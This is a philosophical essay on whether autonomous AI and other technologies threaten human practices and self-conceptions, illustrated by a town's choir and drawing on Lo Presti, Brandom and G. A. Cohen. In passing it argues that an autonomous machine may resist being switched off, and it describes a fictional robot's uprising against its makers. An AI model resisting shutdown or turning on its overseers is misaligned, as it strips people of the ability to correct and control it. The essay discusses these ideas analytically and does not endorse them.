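# Threats from Technology to Human Ways of Life and to Conceptions of Human Nature

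## Three things a technology can threaten

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether a new technology can harm people without harming their health, safety or incomes. Those who think so usually say that the technology threatens "humanity" or "what makes us human". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised such a worry in 1976. According to the philosopher Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, Weizenbaum feared that research that treats the human mind as just like a computer devalues human ways of life. Others have since raised similar worries about genome editing, brain implants and social robots.

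In these complaints, "humanity" can mean how people live, what they believe about themselves, or what they are. An argument that holds for one of these may fail for another.

A way of life is a community's shared practices together with the standards by which its members judge what is right or correct. Lo Presti defines it more narrowly, as the standards alone. A practice is a cooperative human activity with its own standards of doing well, such as mathematics, nursing or choral singing. A way of life is damaged when a practice dies out, or when people still perform it but can no longer tell good work from bad. A change in standards is not damage in itself, because standards change constantly as people follow, bend and argue over them.

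A conception of human nature is a belief about what human beings essentially are and what sets them apart. One example is "Man is a rational animal", a slogan that tradition credits to Aristotle. Another is the machine picture, the belief that a human being is, in all that matters, an information-processing machine. Evidence can refute a conception, but people can also abandon an unrefuted one because it no longer fits the way they work or talk. They can also keep it in a degraded form, repeating the old phrases about human dignity without drawing any conclusions from them.

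Human nature itself is what human beings are in fact like, whatever anyone believes about it. This is the most disputed of the three ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* describes a dispute over whether the term refers to anything at all, since the human species, like any other, is a product of evolution. Some philosophers argue that humans have no essence and therefore no nature. Others, as Ramsey (2023) points out in *Human Nature*, defend accounts on which a nature needs no essence. For asking about threats, it is enough to take human nature as the capacities and dispositions that human beings typically have, such as learning a language or grieving for the dead.

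Technology can alter a nature in this sense, for instance through inherited genetic changes, which may or may not also damage it. According to the Encyclopedia, some people believe that specific moral prohibitions protect the properties that make up human nature. An old, thin usage oversimplifies the question of damage by defining human nature as whatever in human beings does not result from intentional human action. Any engineered trait then falls outside human nature by definition, but whether the trait is damaging should depend on what it does to people.

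### A town and its choir

Suppose a town has had a choir for a hundred years. Thirty people rehearse on Thursdays and sing at weddings, at funerals and at a concert in December. They know what a clean entry sounds like, and they notice when someone drowns out a neighbour. The townspeople also think of singing, though they seldom say so, as people together expressing something they feel or believe.

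Then recorded music becomes cheap and good. The church buys loudspeakers, and the undertaker puts together a playlist. The conductor retires, and nobody looks very hard for a new one. Twenty years later no one in the town can hold an alto line, yet anyone there would still explain what singing is the way their grandparents would have, and they think of singers as people always did. The town has lost a practice without changing its conception of human beings.

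Alternatively, the choir might keep singing, but its members have read that a song is a sequence of sounds with certain regularities and that the human throat is one of several devices for producing it, and they have come to believe there is nothing more to say. They still rehearse, and the conductor still scolds the sopranos for going flat. But when a widow thanks them for what they sang at the grave, they privately think she is wrong to hear a message in a pattern of sounds. The practice and its standards have survived, but the singers' conception of what they are doing has changed, perhaps for the worse.

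Both changes can also happen together. The choir closes, and the townspeople conclude that they have lost little, since the loudspeakers put out the same patterns. These are two separate losses, because they have different remedies. Money for a conductor might bring back the singing but not the old belief, which a good argument might restore even if the choir never rehearsed again.

Perhaps neither happens. The singers use the recordings to learn their parts, sing somewhat better in December, and think about singing as they always did. Much technology works like this. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, Hopster (2021) calls technologies that mainly consolidate what people already do "socially sustaining", and gives wastewater treatment as an example.

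An invented town can show that these combinations are possible, but not that they last. Singers who regard their singing as producing patterns may become discouraged and disband within a year, and a town without singers may slowly forget why anyone thought singing was special. We need evidence to know how often one change leads to the other.

Human nature stays the same in every version of the story. To alter human nature, a technology would have to affect the singers themselves, for example through an inherited genetic change that left people unable to hear two notes as a chord. If this change spread unnoticed, people might go on believing, wrongly, that human beings are musical animals.

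### Loss, error and reasons for caring

The singers who now think of singing as pattern production may have lost something or learned something. If they used to believe that no machine could ever produce a chorale that moves a listener to tears, and a machine then did, they were mistaken. But if their old view was true and they dropped it because the machine impressed them, the technology caused a loss. The two cases look alike from outside, so telling them apart takes an argument about what singers are really like. This is why human nature has to stay in the discussion even when no technology is altering it.

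A false belief can also be useful for a long time. Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, argue that concepts can have false principles built into them. The concept of absolute time, for example, includes the claim that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer. Physicists have shown that claim to be false, but people still rely on it to catch trains. A conception of human nature could likewise be mistaken and still hold a community together. Someone who regrets losing it is then objecting to the effects of learning the truth, and that objection needs its own defense.

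Unlike a belief, a practice is neither true nor false, so evidence cannot refute it. Evidence can only undercut a belief that the practice depends on. For example, a choir that sang only to keep hail off the vines would have no reason to sing once people understood what causes hail.

People can also have different reasons to mind a loss. The town may value its choir because it gets lonely people out of the house and pays for the church roof. A walking club and an annual fair might then fully make up for losing the choir. But if the town values the choir for its own sake, it still loses something it values, even if a substitute has the same effects.

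Philosophers call the value that a thing has for its own sake its final value. They used to assume that this value must be intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on the thing's internal properties. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) distinguishes the two ideas, and *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) lists her among several philosophers who hold that some final values are not intrinsic. This affects whether a machine can replace something people value. A town may treasure its choir as an end because this choir sang at everyone's grandparents' funerals, though it sounds no better than the one in the next valley. A recording can reproduce every note of a performance but cannot acquire that history, so it would not have the same value to the town.

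Worries about conceptions of human nature divide in the same way. Some people fear the picture of humans as machines because they expect those who accept it to treat one another worse. They value the older conception for its effects, so their fear is ultimately about ways of life, and evidence about behaviour could confirm or dispel it. Others think it is bad for people to misunderstand themselves even if nobody behaves differently, so studies of behaviour cannot resolve their worry.

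### Social and conceptual disruption

Recent ethics of technology distinguishes social disruption from conceptual disruption, which looks much like the contrast between ways of life and conceptions of human nature. *Introduction*, by van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues in a 2023 book on socially disruptive technologies, describes social disruption as change that stops important aspects of society from continuing as they were and so generates disorder or upheaval. It describes conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead people to revise the concept.

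After the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s, people married later, and the share of women among law and medical students rose sharply. The mechanical ventilator, by contrast, produced patients with a beating heart and no brain activity, and doctors no longer knew whether to class them as alive or dead. A medical committee eventually proposed a new concept, brain death.

So far the two distinctions correspond. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023), the closing chapter of the same book, states that social disruptions may involve concepts but need not. The town that lost its choir but kept its view of singers would be an example of a social disruption that doesn't involve concepts, if the loss counts as a disruption.

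A technology may well end a practice without leaving people uncertain about how to go on. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, gives the example of the refrigerator, which ended daily ice deliveries. Nobody with a refrigerator had to wonder whether they still needed the ice. Lane also discusses an imaginary world, taken from earlier work by Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in which the contraceptive pill appears and everyone simply adjusts to a new way of doing things. Lane would call that change momentous but not disruptive, because nobody is uncertain about how to go on. A choir can also disappear without such uncertainty, but that does not console the people who loved it.

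The newest definition widens this gap. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, stress that these technologies make it harder for people to orient themselves among norms and to coordinate with each other. They therefore treat disruption as to that extent bad, at least in a narrow sense, while allowing that it may lead to moral progress. Hopster's earlier paper had left open whether disruption is good or bad. Disorientation is a burden, and Anderson and colleagues are right to give it separate attention. But a community can be badly disoriented and still keep its practices, and it can also lose all of them without feeling disoriented.

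Conceptual disruption also fits conceptions of human nature imperfectly. Hopster et al. borrow the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the rival conceptions people can have of it. The disillusioned singers still have the concept of a human being and apply it to the same creatures as before, but their account of those creatures has changed. Hopster et al. accept that a challenge to a conception may count as conceptual disruption, but they warn against equating it with the disruption of a concept. They also observe that thinkers have disputed the meaning of "human nature" throughout intellectual history, so there may be no settled meaning for a new technology to disrupt.

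Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, avoids this difficulty by looking at the inferences that connect concepts, whether or not any single concept has changed. The singers used to infer from "she sang it" that "she meant something by it", and now they don't, which is a large change whatever one calls it. They may have made it without any confusion, as astronomers did when they discovered planets around other stars. Marchiori and Scharp point out that the astronomers agreed these objects were not planets as they had defined the word, and introduced a new concept without hesitation.

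The scheme of van de Poel and colleagues also does not separate human nature from beliefs about it. They put both in a single "human domain", along with human capabilities and sensory experience. This does no harm when mapping a field of research, but it matters when judging threats, because a brain implant that changes how people think would fall into the same domain as a chatbot that changes only their beliefs about what thinking is.

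### Where autonomous AI comes in

Autonomous AI is an artificial system that chooses its own means to a goal. Lo Presti also distinguishes a stronger sense, in which the system chooses its own goals too. As of late 2026, autonomous AI consists mainly of agents, which are programs that use large language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of these tasks would take a skilled person a day or more. The agents' overall goals still come mostly from the people who build and use them.

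Such a system could end the choir's rehearsals by composing and performing whatever the town wants to hear. It could also change what the singers think they are doing when they rehearse, even if the choir continues. It is less clear how it could alter human nature, except by helping someone design a drug, implant or genetic edit that did so. The philosophical dispute about AI is therefore mostly about practices and self-conceptions, and philosophers rank these very differently. G. A. Cohen's defence of existing valuable things gives a reason to preserve the choir, Jürgen Habermas gives most weight to human beings' shared understanding of themselves, and Lo Presti thinks that AI endangers only one theory of what it is to be human. The question for the town is whether autonomous AI would give its people reason to fear for their choir, their idea of what a singer is, or neither.

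## The view that AI threatens a theory of humanity and not human life

Lo Presti thinks the townspeople need not fear for their choir, because AI endangers only a theory about human beings. In his view, the threat disappears for anyone who looks at AI without that theory. This conclusion depends heavily on how he defines a way of life, autonomy and a threat.

He counts only standards as a way of life, so the choir's way of life is its sense of what makes an entry clean or a line too loud. The Thursday rehearsals matter because they are where the singers keep that sense alive. He uses "human value" to mean one particular standard. He contrasts standards with rails laid to infinity, an image he borrows from Wittgenstein, because people keep extending their standards as they go.

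Lo Presti distinguishes two grades of autonomy. Machines with the lower grade choose only their means, while those with the higher grade also choose their goals. Lo Presti illustrates the distinction with the television series *Westworld*, in which robots act out Wild West stories in a theme park. The robot Teddy loves the robot Dolores because the story requires it. Dolores begins as a charming lady in the same story, but later questions whether she should have that goal. She decides she should not, and plans an uprising against the people who built her, even if it requires deaths.

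He describes the threat from such machines in two ways. He first describes a fear about rank, that human ways of life might lose a value people thought belonged to them alone because machines had become their equals. He then lists things that machines might do: choose means that conflict with human standards (which he labels 1a), choose ends that conflict with them (1b), or directly harm people's bodies and minds (2). A debt-collection program that learned to telephone debtors at family funerals would be a case of 1a, since its owners chose the end and the program found the means. Dolores's uprising is a case of 1b, and also of 2 when the shooting starts. He ranks harm alone as worse than conflict alone, and the two together as worst.

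### Two accounts of human intelligence

According to what Lo Presti calls common empiricism, human intelligence is a far more complex version of a dog's ability to associate things. A dog that attends rehearsals soon learns that when the conductor's hands go up, noise follows. If it hears the noise from the yard, it may also behave as though the hands have gone up. People sort what they sense into classes of things that go together, and use one member of a class to infer another. They can also let a word stand for the whole class, so a singer who has the word "entry" can plan one without seeing a conductor or hearing any music.

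He grants that this account has attractions. It requires no soul, and it fits what biologists believe about evolution, since on this account people differ from pigeons only in complexity. But it also allows machines to be intelligent. If intelligence is a matter of sorting and responding well, it makes no difference whether a thing does so with neurons or circuits, and Dolores does so as well as anyone. For all an empiricist can tell, she would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, and she has beliefs and desires just as people do. Lo Presti concludes that people would then have no non-arbitrary ground for calling their goals more appropriate than hers. He connects this with Weizenbaum's fear about treating the mind as a computer.

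Normative rationalists think that sorting and responding, however complex, are not enough to make someone a thinker. A soprano who comes in a bar early has made a mistake, and she would still be wrong if the choir always came in early, so counting how often this happens can't show that it is a mistake. She is wrong by a standard that the choir applies to her and that she accepts. Rationalists hold that all believing and acting is like this, and that a thinker is someone who answers to others, under shared norms, for what she says and does. On this view, thinking depends on brains but does not happen in them. Lo Presti cites the philosopher Pierre Steiner, who compares the brain's part in thinking to the muscles' part in a meaningful action. Muscles raise the conductor's arm, but the movement is a cue only because the choir treats it as one.

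By this standard Dolores does not think at all. Lo Presti calls beings like her tremendously advanced versions of a photocell, the light sensor that opens a shop door. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People fear for the special worth of human life when they believe that a machine could have the same kind of intelligence as a human being.
2. If common empiricism is true, a complex enough machine would have it.
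3. If normative rationalism is true, complexity is never enough, because a thinker must also belong to a community whose members hold one another to shared norms.
4. So the fear comes from common empiricism and not from the machines, and it disappears for anyone who adopts normative rationalism.

### Persons and commitments

The rationalist account owes most to two American philosophers. One of them, Sellars, argued in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962) that to call something a person is to do more than describe it. "Featherless biped" describes a human being, but to think of that human being as a person is to think of oneself as tied to them by rights and duties. More basically, it is to think of oneself and them as belonging to one community, whose members all think of themselves as members. The community's principles are its most general shared intentions, which take the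 form "we shall do this in circumstances like these".

Sellars insists that such a "we" is more than a collection of private intentions. Thirty people in a church who each happen to intend to stand up at noon do not yet share an intention, but they do when any of them could whisper to a neighbour who stays seated, "We stand for this part." Sellars allows that dolphins and Martians could be persons in this sense, and Lo Presti sees no reason in principle to exclude AI.

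Robert Brandom, who developed these ideas, uses the word "sapience" for the capacity to give reasons, ask for them and stand by them when challenged. Lo Presti contrasts it with "sentience", by which he means responding reliably to stimuli, whether or not the creature has any conscious experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) explains that someone understands a claim only to the extent that she can tell what follows from it and what it follows from.

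Suppose the choir's secretary tells a colleague, "The funeral is in the church at noon on Saturday." Because both accept that the church holds only one service at a time, she has also committed herself to the claim that no wedding can take place there then, even if she hasn't thought of it. If she promised a couple that hour for their wedding last week, she now has to take back one of the two statements, even if she doesn't want to. Her colleague may also ask how she knows about the funeral, and "the undertaker rang" is a good enough answer. She doesn't have to foresee everything that follows from her statement, but if she could see none of its consequences and give no reason for it, her colleague could not count her as believing it.

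The church's answering machine could play the same sentence, and it might be just as accurate. But nobody would accuse the machine of breaking its word to the couple. People would complain to whoever recorded the message.

Several recent writers treat language models as somewhat like answering machines. *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?* (Kublikowski 2025) draws on Brandom to argue that understanding and normative commitment still distinguish human intelligence. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the models as producing candidate moves in the exchange of reasons, while human beings decide what standing those moves have. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* classifies the models' output as simulated assertion.

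Even a sympathetic reader can reject this demanding standard for having a mind. *Brandom and the brutes* welcomes much in Brandom's approach but finds no good reason to reserve intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things, for creatures that use language. If that is right, a dog can believe that the singing has started without being able to defend the belief. Perhaps Dolores could too, which would distinguish her from a photocell even if she never joined a community.

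### If machines learned to reason

Lo Presti considers the objection that AI might become sapient and so bring the threat back. He concedes that this might happen, and that he has only pushed the issue one step back. But he thinks engineers alone cannot make AIs sapient. People may supply the circuitry that a community of AIs would need, but the AIs would have to recognise one another as answerable to common norms, and a community that humans imposed on them would not be their own. Treating AIs as persons would not make them sapient either, just as a cat does not become sapient when people treat it as a person. He is more worried about the effect on the cat, since an owner who really took it for an equal would blame it for breaking rules that it had no part in making and cannot follow.

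Machines, however, probably wouldn't have to manage this alone, because human babies don't. Brandom points out that infants start without language and that training brings them into the exchange of reasons. Nobody thinks their membership is fake because adults arranged it. Lo Presti could correctly reply that children must eventually take part for themselves, but a machine that people had trained to take part would then qualify too. He also quotes Sellars at length on persons but omits a relevant sentence, which says that the widest community a person belongs to consists of those with whom he can enter into meaningful discourse. By that test, an AI could become a person by talking with people, without first founding a society of machines.

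Brandom even accepts the Turing test as a criterion of sapience. If something can't be distinguished from other speakers, however long and wide-ranging the conversation, he sees no point in denying that it talks and thinks. If Dolores could pass the test, as the empiricist supposes, she would be sapient by this criterion, and the rationalist would have no grounds for comparing her to a photocell.

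Brandom doubts that anyone could build such a speaker by programming it to combine simpler skills, of a kind that creatures without language might have. The main obstacle he sees is the way people revise their beliefs. Every new fact changes countless other things in some trivial respect. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge starts up, every particle in every floor becomes a fridgeon, but this gives nobody a reason to stop trusting the floor. A speaker has to ignore endless facts like this one and still notice the rare fact that matters. Brandom does not see how a programmer could assemble that skill from the skills of creatures that could never think of a fridgeon. He admits that his argument is not conclusive, and it applies only to this kind of programming, since he also holds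 that training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to assemble from simpler ones.

Lo Presti expects that any danger from sapient AIs, if they appeared, would be familiar, because meeting them would be like one human community meeting another with different standards. He acknowledges that such meetings have not always gone well, and suggests that some dark periods of history arose because one group adopted a standard of sapience that let it treat others as mere animals. Sapient AIs could treat people the same way, or could argue against doing so.

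Lo Presti nonetheless suggests that AI may become less threatening as it becomes more advanced. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but Lo Presti thinks the warning applies better to AI that falls short of this. Machines that set their own standards could weigh reasons, so people could at least argue with them when standards clashed. A machine that only picks means to a fixed end cannot consider whether the end is worth pursuing, and if such a machine is dangerous, his remedy is to switch it off.

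This comparison works only if a machine that chooses its own goals can also reason about them. Lo Presti describes one that cannot, Dolores, who chooses her goals but in the middle of his paper does not count as a thinker by rationalist standards. By the end, he treats machines with the same grade of autonomy as reasoners who can say "we". A machine that chose its own goals but could not respond to reasons would combine the worst features of both cases, since nobody would have set its goals and nobody could persuade it to change them. So if advanced AI were less threatening, it would have to be because it responds to reasons, and greater autonomy does not guarantee that it will.

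Being able to reason with another community offers limited protection against it. Hernán Cortés and Moctezuma could talk through interpreters when they met in 1519, yet within two years the Aztec capital was in ruins. If an encounter with sapient AI would resemble encounters between human communities, it could destroy a way of life, as some of those encounters did.

### Equality and danger

How well the argument answers the fear about rank depends on how good the theory behind it is. Lo Presti says that he has not argued against common empiricism and that human beings may be what empiricists take them to be. If they are, Dolores is their equal, and people who thought human intelligence was unique were mistaken. Telling those people that their fear comes from common empiricism would then be no comfort. Someone who cannot decide between the two accounts has reason to stay somewhat worried.

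The claim that AI endangers common empiricism is also odd. Empiricists of this kind expect a complex enough machine to think, so they would take the arrival of one as confirmation. The danger is to people who believe both that human intelligence is complex sorting and responding and that it gives human life a worth nothing else could have. They could give up the second belief and lose less than Lo Presti implies. If Dolores turned out to be anyone's equal, human life would no longer be unique in its value, but it would be as valuable as before, just as a first child is worth no less after a second is born. People would also still have grounds for objecting to her uprising, since they object to one another's violent plans without first showing that the planner is less intelligent than they are.

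Normative rationalism also only partly protects human uniqueness. Lo Presti does not deny that Dolores may be entitled to the same rights as humans, and he thinks people arguably ought to treat sentient machines as having rights, such as a right not to suffer harm. Humans and machines would then share some moral standing even if only humans reasoned. Even a threat only to a theory of humanity may be harmful, if Sellars was right that people with a radically different conception of themselves would be a radically different kind of people.

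The argument has a gap when it comes to the fear of conflict and harm. Lo Presti argues that because AIs are not on a par with human beings, they do not in themselves threaten human ways of life. But something can destroy a practice without being on a par with the people who keep it. The loudspeakers that led the town's choir to close were not on a par with its altos. The blight that reached Ireland's potato fields in 1845 could not reason, but the famine that followed killed or drove abroad a great many Irish speakers, and the language has never recovered its former place.

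John Searle had made a similar argument in 2014, in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes him as writing that such computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so there is no real danger that they will rise up and kill us. The mathematician Olle Häggström challenged him on Oxford University Press's blog. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, replied that Searle's points about minds had little bearing on Bostrom's concerns.

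Chalmers had already explained in *The Singularity* that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly intelligent or conscious. The online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* reproduces the passage. Searle answered that fearing a malicious machine makes sense only if the malice is real. That is a fair point about malice, but a machine can do great damage without it, as the blight did.

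Lo Presti could give a better answer, because he defines a way of life narrowly. If a way of life consists of standards, perhaps only something that can hold a standard can challenge one. A flood can destroy a house without giving anyone a reason to reject the building code. An unreasoning machine might likewise do people terrible harm without changing their sense of right and wrong. Engineers and governments would have to deal with that harm, as they do with floods, but philosophers would have no special threat to humanity to explain.

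This answer fails on his own account of what keeps standards going. He says they exist in constant change, as people articulate them and follow or ignore them in practice. If people stop doing this for any reason, the standards lapse. Once people in the town stop singing, they no longer wince at a flat entry, and in a generation or so nobody there can recognise one. A machine with no views about music can bring this about, so the choir's standards can lose everyone who holds them without being refuted.

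Pulling the plug is sensible advice for sudden harm from a machine that someone controls, and Lo Presti deserves credit for admitting, as Searle did not, that unreasoning machines may be more dangerous than reasoning ones. But a machine with even the lower grade of autonomy chooses its own means, and staying switched on is a means to almost any end, so it may resist being unplugged. Unplugging also does nothing for people who fear a loss of rank. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and expected that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

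Being able to switch a machine off is least useful when the machine does harm slowly and people are happy with it. The town could have switched off the loudspeakers that replaced its church choir at any time in twenty years, but nobody wanted to. By the time someone missed the choir, no one left could hold an alto line, so switching off the loudspeakers would only have made the church quiet.

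## The view that existing practices deserve protection

The townspeople got more of what they wanted at each step in the choir's decline. Anyone who thinks the town should still have kept its singers has to explain what the singers provided that the loudspeakers didn't, and why that matters more than what the townspeople gained.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known account of what is lost. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines a child who plays chess only to win candy. Candy is an external good of chess because the child could get it in other ways, just as adults can get money or prestige in other ways. Internal goods come only from playing chess or a very similar game. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, gives tactical awareness and strategic imagination as examples. A child who wants only candy has every reason to cheat, but one who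 has begun to care about the game would be cheating only herself.

MacIntyre's other example is portrait painting. Its internal goods include excellent portraits and, as the Edinburgh post quotes him, "the good of a certain kind of life", that of a painter. A machine may be able to produce the portraits, but it cannot give anyone a painter's life. The loudspeakers likewise played the town's funeral music, but nobody learned from them to keep singing their own part while the tenors sang theirs. MacIntyre also thinks that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. If so, the townspeople who never sang were badly placed to judge what would be lost in the change.

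This explains what the town lost, but it doesn't show that the town should have refused the change. Suppose the singers had left to form an orchestra, and everyone agreed that its internal goods were somewhat richer than the choir's. MacIntyre's distinction gives no reason to prefer the choir. For that, we need an argument for keeping a good thing when a better one is available.

### Cohen's bias in favour of what exists

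G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, defended this view in his last years. According to the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of his writings, he began developing his argument when someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen, who did not support the Conservative Party, gives three grounds for this bias.

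Particular value is the value a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a story about Michelangelo. He has carved his *David* from a unique block of stone, and later realises that he could break it up and use the material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen would say that he should leave *David* intact. Someone who would happily make the exchange values the statue only for the beauty it contains, and we can't cherish a thing if we are that willing to replace it with something better.

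Personal value comes from a thing's relation to a particular person. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable. A woman whose mother sang alto in the choir has a reason of this kind to want it to continue that a newcomer to the town lacks.

Cohen's remaining reason is that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to their purposes. He imagines a man who inspects his body and replaces one defective piece of flesh after another with perfect artificial parts. Cohen calls this ghastly and expects most people to agree.

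Pugh and colleagues suspect that history explains much of our reaction to these examples. In a variation on their story, Michelangelo finishes *Eve* without harming *David*, and immediately thinks of an even better statue he could make by destroying *Eve*. Few people would mind much if he did, although *Eve* exists and is beautiful, because it lacks the centuries of admirers that *David* has had. By the same reasoning, a hundred-year-old choir has a much stronger claim to protection than one that began last month.

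### How big a gain would be enough?

Cohen thought people should replace a valuable thing if the gain is large enough. Suppose the choir is worth 10 on some scale and the orchestra would be worth 12. Someone who wants only to maximise value makes the change, because the town gains 2. A conservative of Cohen's kind makes it only if the gain exceeds some margin, *k*. If *k* is 3, the choir stays, and the town knowingly gives up 2 units of value. If the orchestra would be worth 14, the gain of 4 exceeds the margin and the choir should go, though people should still regret losing it.

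Bader (2013), in a review of the posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the rule as *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is the value of the old thing, *y* is the value of the new one, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight the old thing gets for existing. Δ(*x*) is therefore *k*, which can differ from one thing to another. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests that this extra weight could come from a multiplier. Someone who counts familiar things at 1.2 times their real worth would count the choir as 12, which makes *k* equal to 2 and leaves the choice balanced. Quigley thinks a multiplier of 3 would be indefensible, since that person would then keep the choir over anything worth less than 30.

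Bader points out that how *k* depends on value also affects which things get saved. Suppose a county can rescue either ten village choirs worth 1 each or one cathedral choir worth 10. A maximiser is indifferent. If *k* is a fixed margin of 3 for everything valuable, the village choirs count for 40 and the cathedral choir for 13. If *k* is a tenth of the square of a thing's value, the village choirs count for 11 and the cathedral choir for 20. A conservative could therefore favour either many modest practices or a few great ones, and the idea of conserving does not determine which.

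Cohen left all this open on purpose. In a passage that Harry Brighouse (2007) quotes in his post *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen says that philosophers like him care more about "what ingredients should go into the cake" than about the proportions. Brighouse objects that how much one value weighs against another is itself a philosophical question. In a comment under the post, the philosopher Thomas Hurka replies that Cohen has run together the claim that philosophers take no interest in how values compare, which is false, and the claim that they have no special skill at comparing them exactly, which may well be true. That seems right. Cohen's argument implies that losing the choir counts as a loss even if the townspeople gain overall, but they can't use it to decide whether to keep the choir unless they have at least a rough idea of *k*.

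The margin also has strange effects when choices come one after another. With *k* at 3, the town should give up a choir worth 10 for something worth 14, but not for something worth 12. If it wrongly takes the 12, the 14 is then only 2 better, so the town should keep the 12, and nobody has reason to correct the mistake. Bader also asks why the new thing should not get its own margin once it exists. If it does, the town has exchanged 10 + 3 for 12 + 3, and people who were right to dread the change should now be glad of it. People often do come to welcome such changes, but if they know beforehand that they will, their dread is a weaker reason to refuse. Bader concludes that adding points to existing things is the wrong way to respect them, and that it would be better to treat them as having a status.

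### Why existing things should have a claim on us

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three accounts of the reason to conserve. Cohen's account, which Nebel calls existential conservatism, holds that if an existing thing is valuable for its own sake, there is reason to preserve it even when something as good or better could replace it. Nebel thinks this is too broad, since nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. It also favours whatever exists now. Nebel imagines All Souls becoming a Christian rock record label. If the transformed college has any value for its own sake, existential conservatism gives a reason to preserve it and none to bring back the old one.

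Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, holds that people have reason to preserve things that are worth valuing and that they do value. Valuing something in this sense means being attached to it, and the townspeople can't be attached to an orchestra that doesn't exist yet. Nebel objects that this view protects too little. He does not value opera himself, but he thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily prevent that. The problem is especially serious when a technology works slowly. After twenty years of loudspeakers, the choir is gone and hardly anyone in the town cares about singing, so people no longer have this reason to resist.

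Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, avoids this. It holds that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them when and because survival is good for them. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and ending the friendship is worse for it. But an orchestra that never comes into existence can't be worse off. The proposal protects the choir only if a choir can fare well or badly apart from its singers. Nebel is inclined to think that many things besides people can fare well or badly, though he doesn't insist on it. If only sentient creatures can, his principle protects the singers but not the choir.

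Quigley defends a looser version of the attitudinal view. On his account, attachment grows out of familiarity, so it can outlast the thing itself and then fade. If the town had replaced its choir with an equally good brass band, it would have some reason to change back a month later and hardly any after thirty years. Breaking an attachment also hurts, which counts against a change. Quigley then asks why people shouldn't train themselves out of such attachments. Drawing on Cohen's idea of accepting the given, he answers that someone who is always ready to replace what they have with something better, whether in marriage or music, is unlikely to be content with anything.

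This account is the most plausible one for everyday cases, partly because it doesn't depend on a special kind of value. It also gives the choir the least secure protection, because a technology that let people give up their old practices gradually and painlessly would remove much of the reason for keeping them.

### Practices that keep changing

Cohen's argument is strongest for objects such as statues, which stay the same, and weaker for practices, which change. Over a hundred years, the choir has replaced all its members several times, and it has also changed most of its repertoire and probably its standards for a good tenor. If a particular thing has to keep its properties, then the choir is not a particular thing that can be conserved.

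Cohen's favourite example, however, was an institution, All Souls College, and he wanted only that it should remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh and colleagues develop this into the idea of organic change, which respects a thing's history and continues its form and function. All Souls went from quills to typewriters to computers without becoming a different place, but turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether it is organic. An incongruous glass tower in the main quad would be just as intrusive if it took fifty years to build, while electricians could wire the whole college in a week without harming it.

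A practice can therefore be a particular thing in roughly the way a river or a language can. For a choir, the most plausible test of whether it is still the same practice is whether its members can justify each change by standards they already share. When the conductor in 1950 asked for less vibrato, she could say that it would let people hear the words, which the singers already wanted. MacIntyre's account also suggests this. *Exclusion and Legitimacy* (Kazakov, 2021) counts a historical dimension among the critical parts of MacIntyre's concept of a practice, along with internal goods and standards of excellence.

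It also matters whether the thing to conserve is this choir or choral singing in general. Cohen's idea of particular value applies most naturally to this choir, which has its own history. If it disbanded, choral singing would survive elsewhere. A technology that emptied every choir in the world would be worse than the sum of those local losses, because nobody could start again by learning from neighbouring choirs. An argument about the value of particular things does not fully account for this additional loss.

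The idea of organic change is least clear in the cases people are likely to argue about. If a program composes the choir's music and corrects the singers' intonation through earpieces, some members will call it the same choir with better tools, and others will say the original choir no longer exists. The margin *k* applies only if this counts as replacing the choir, so the members have to settle that question before they can do the calculation.

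### The same premise, for and against new technology

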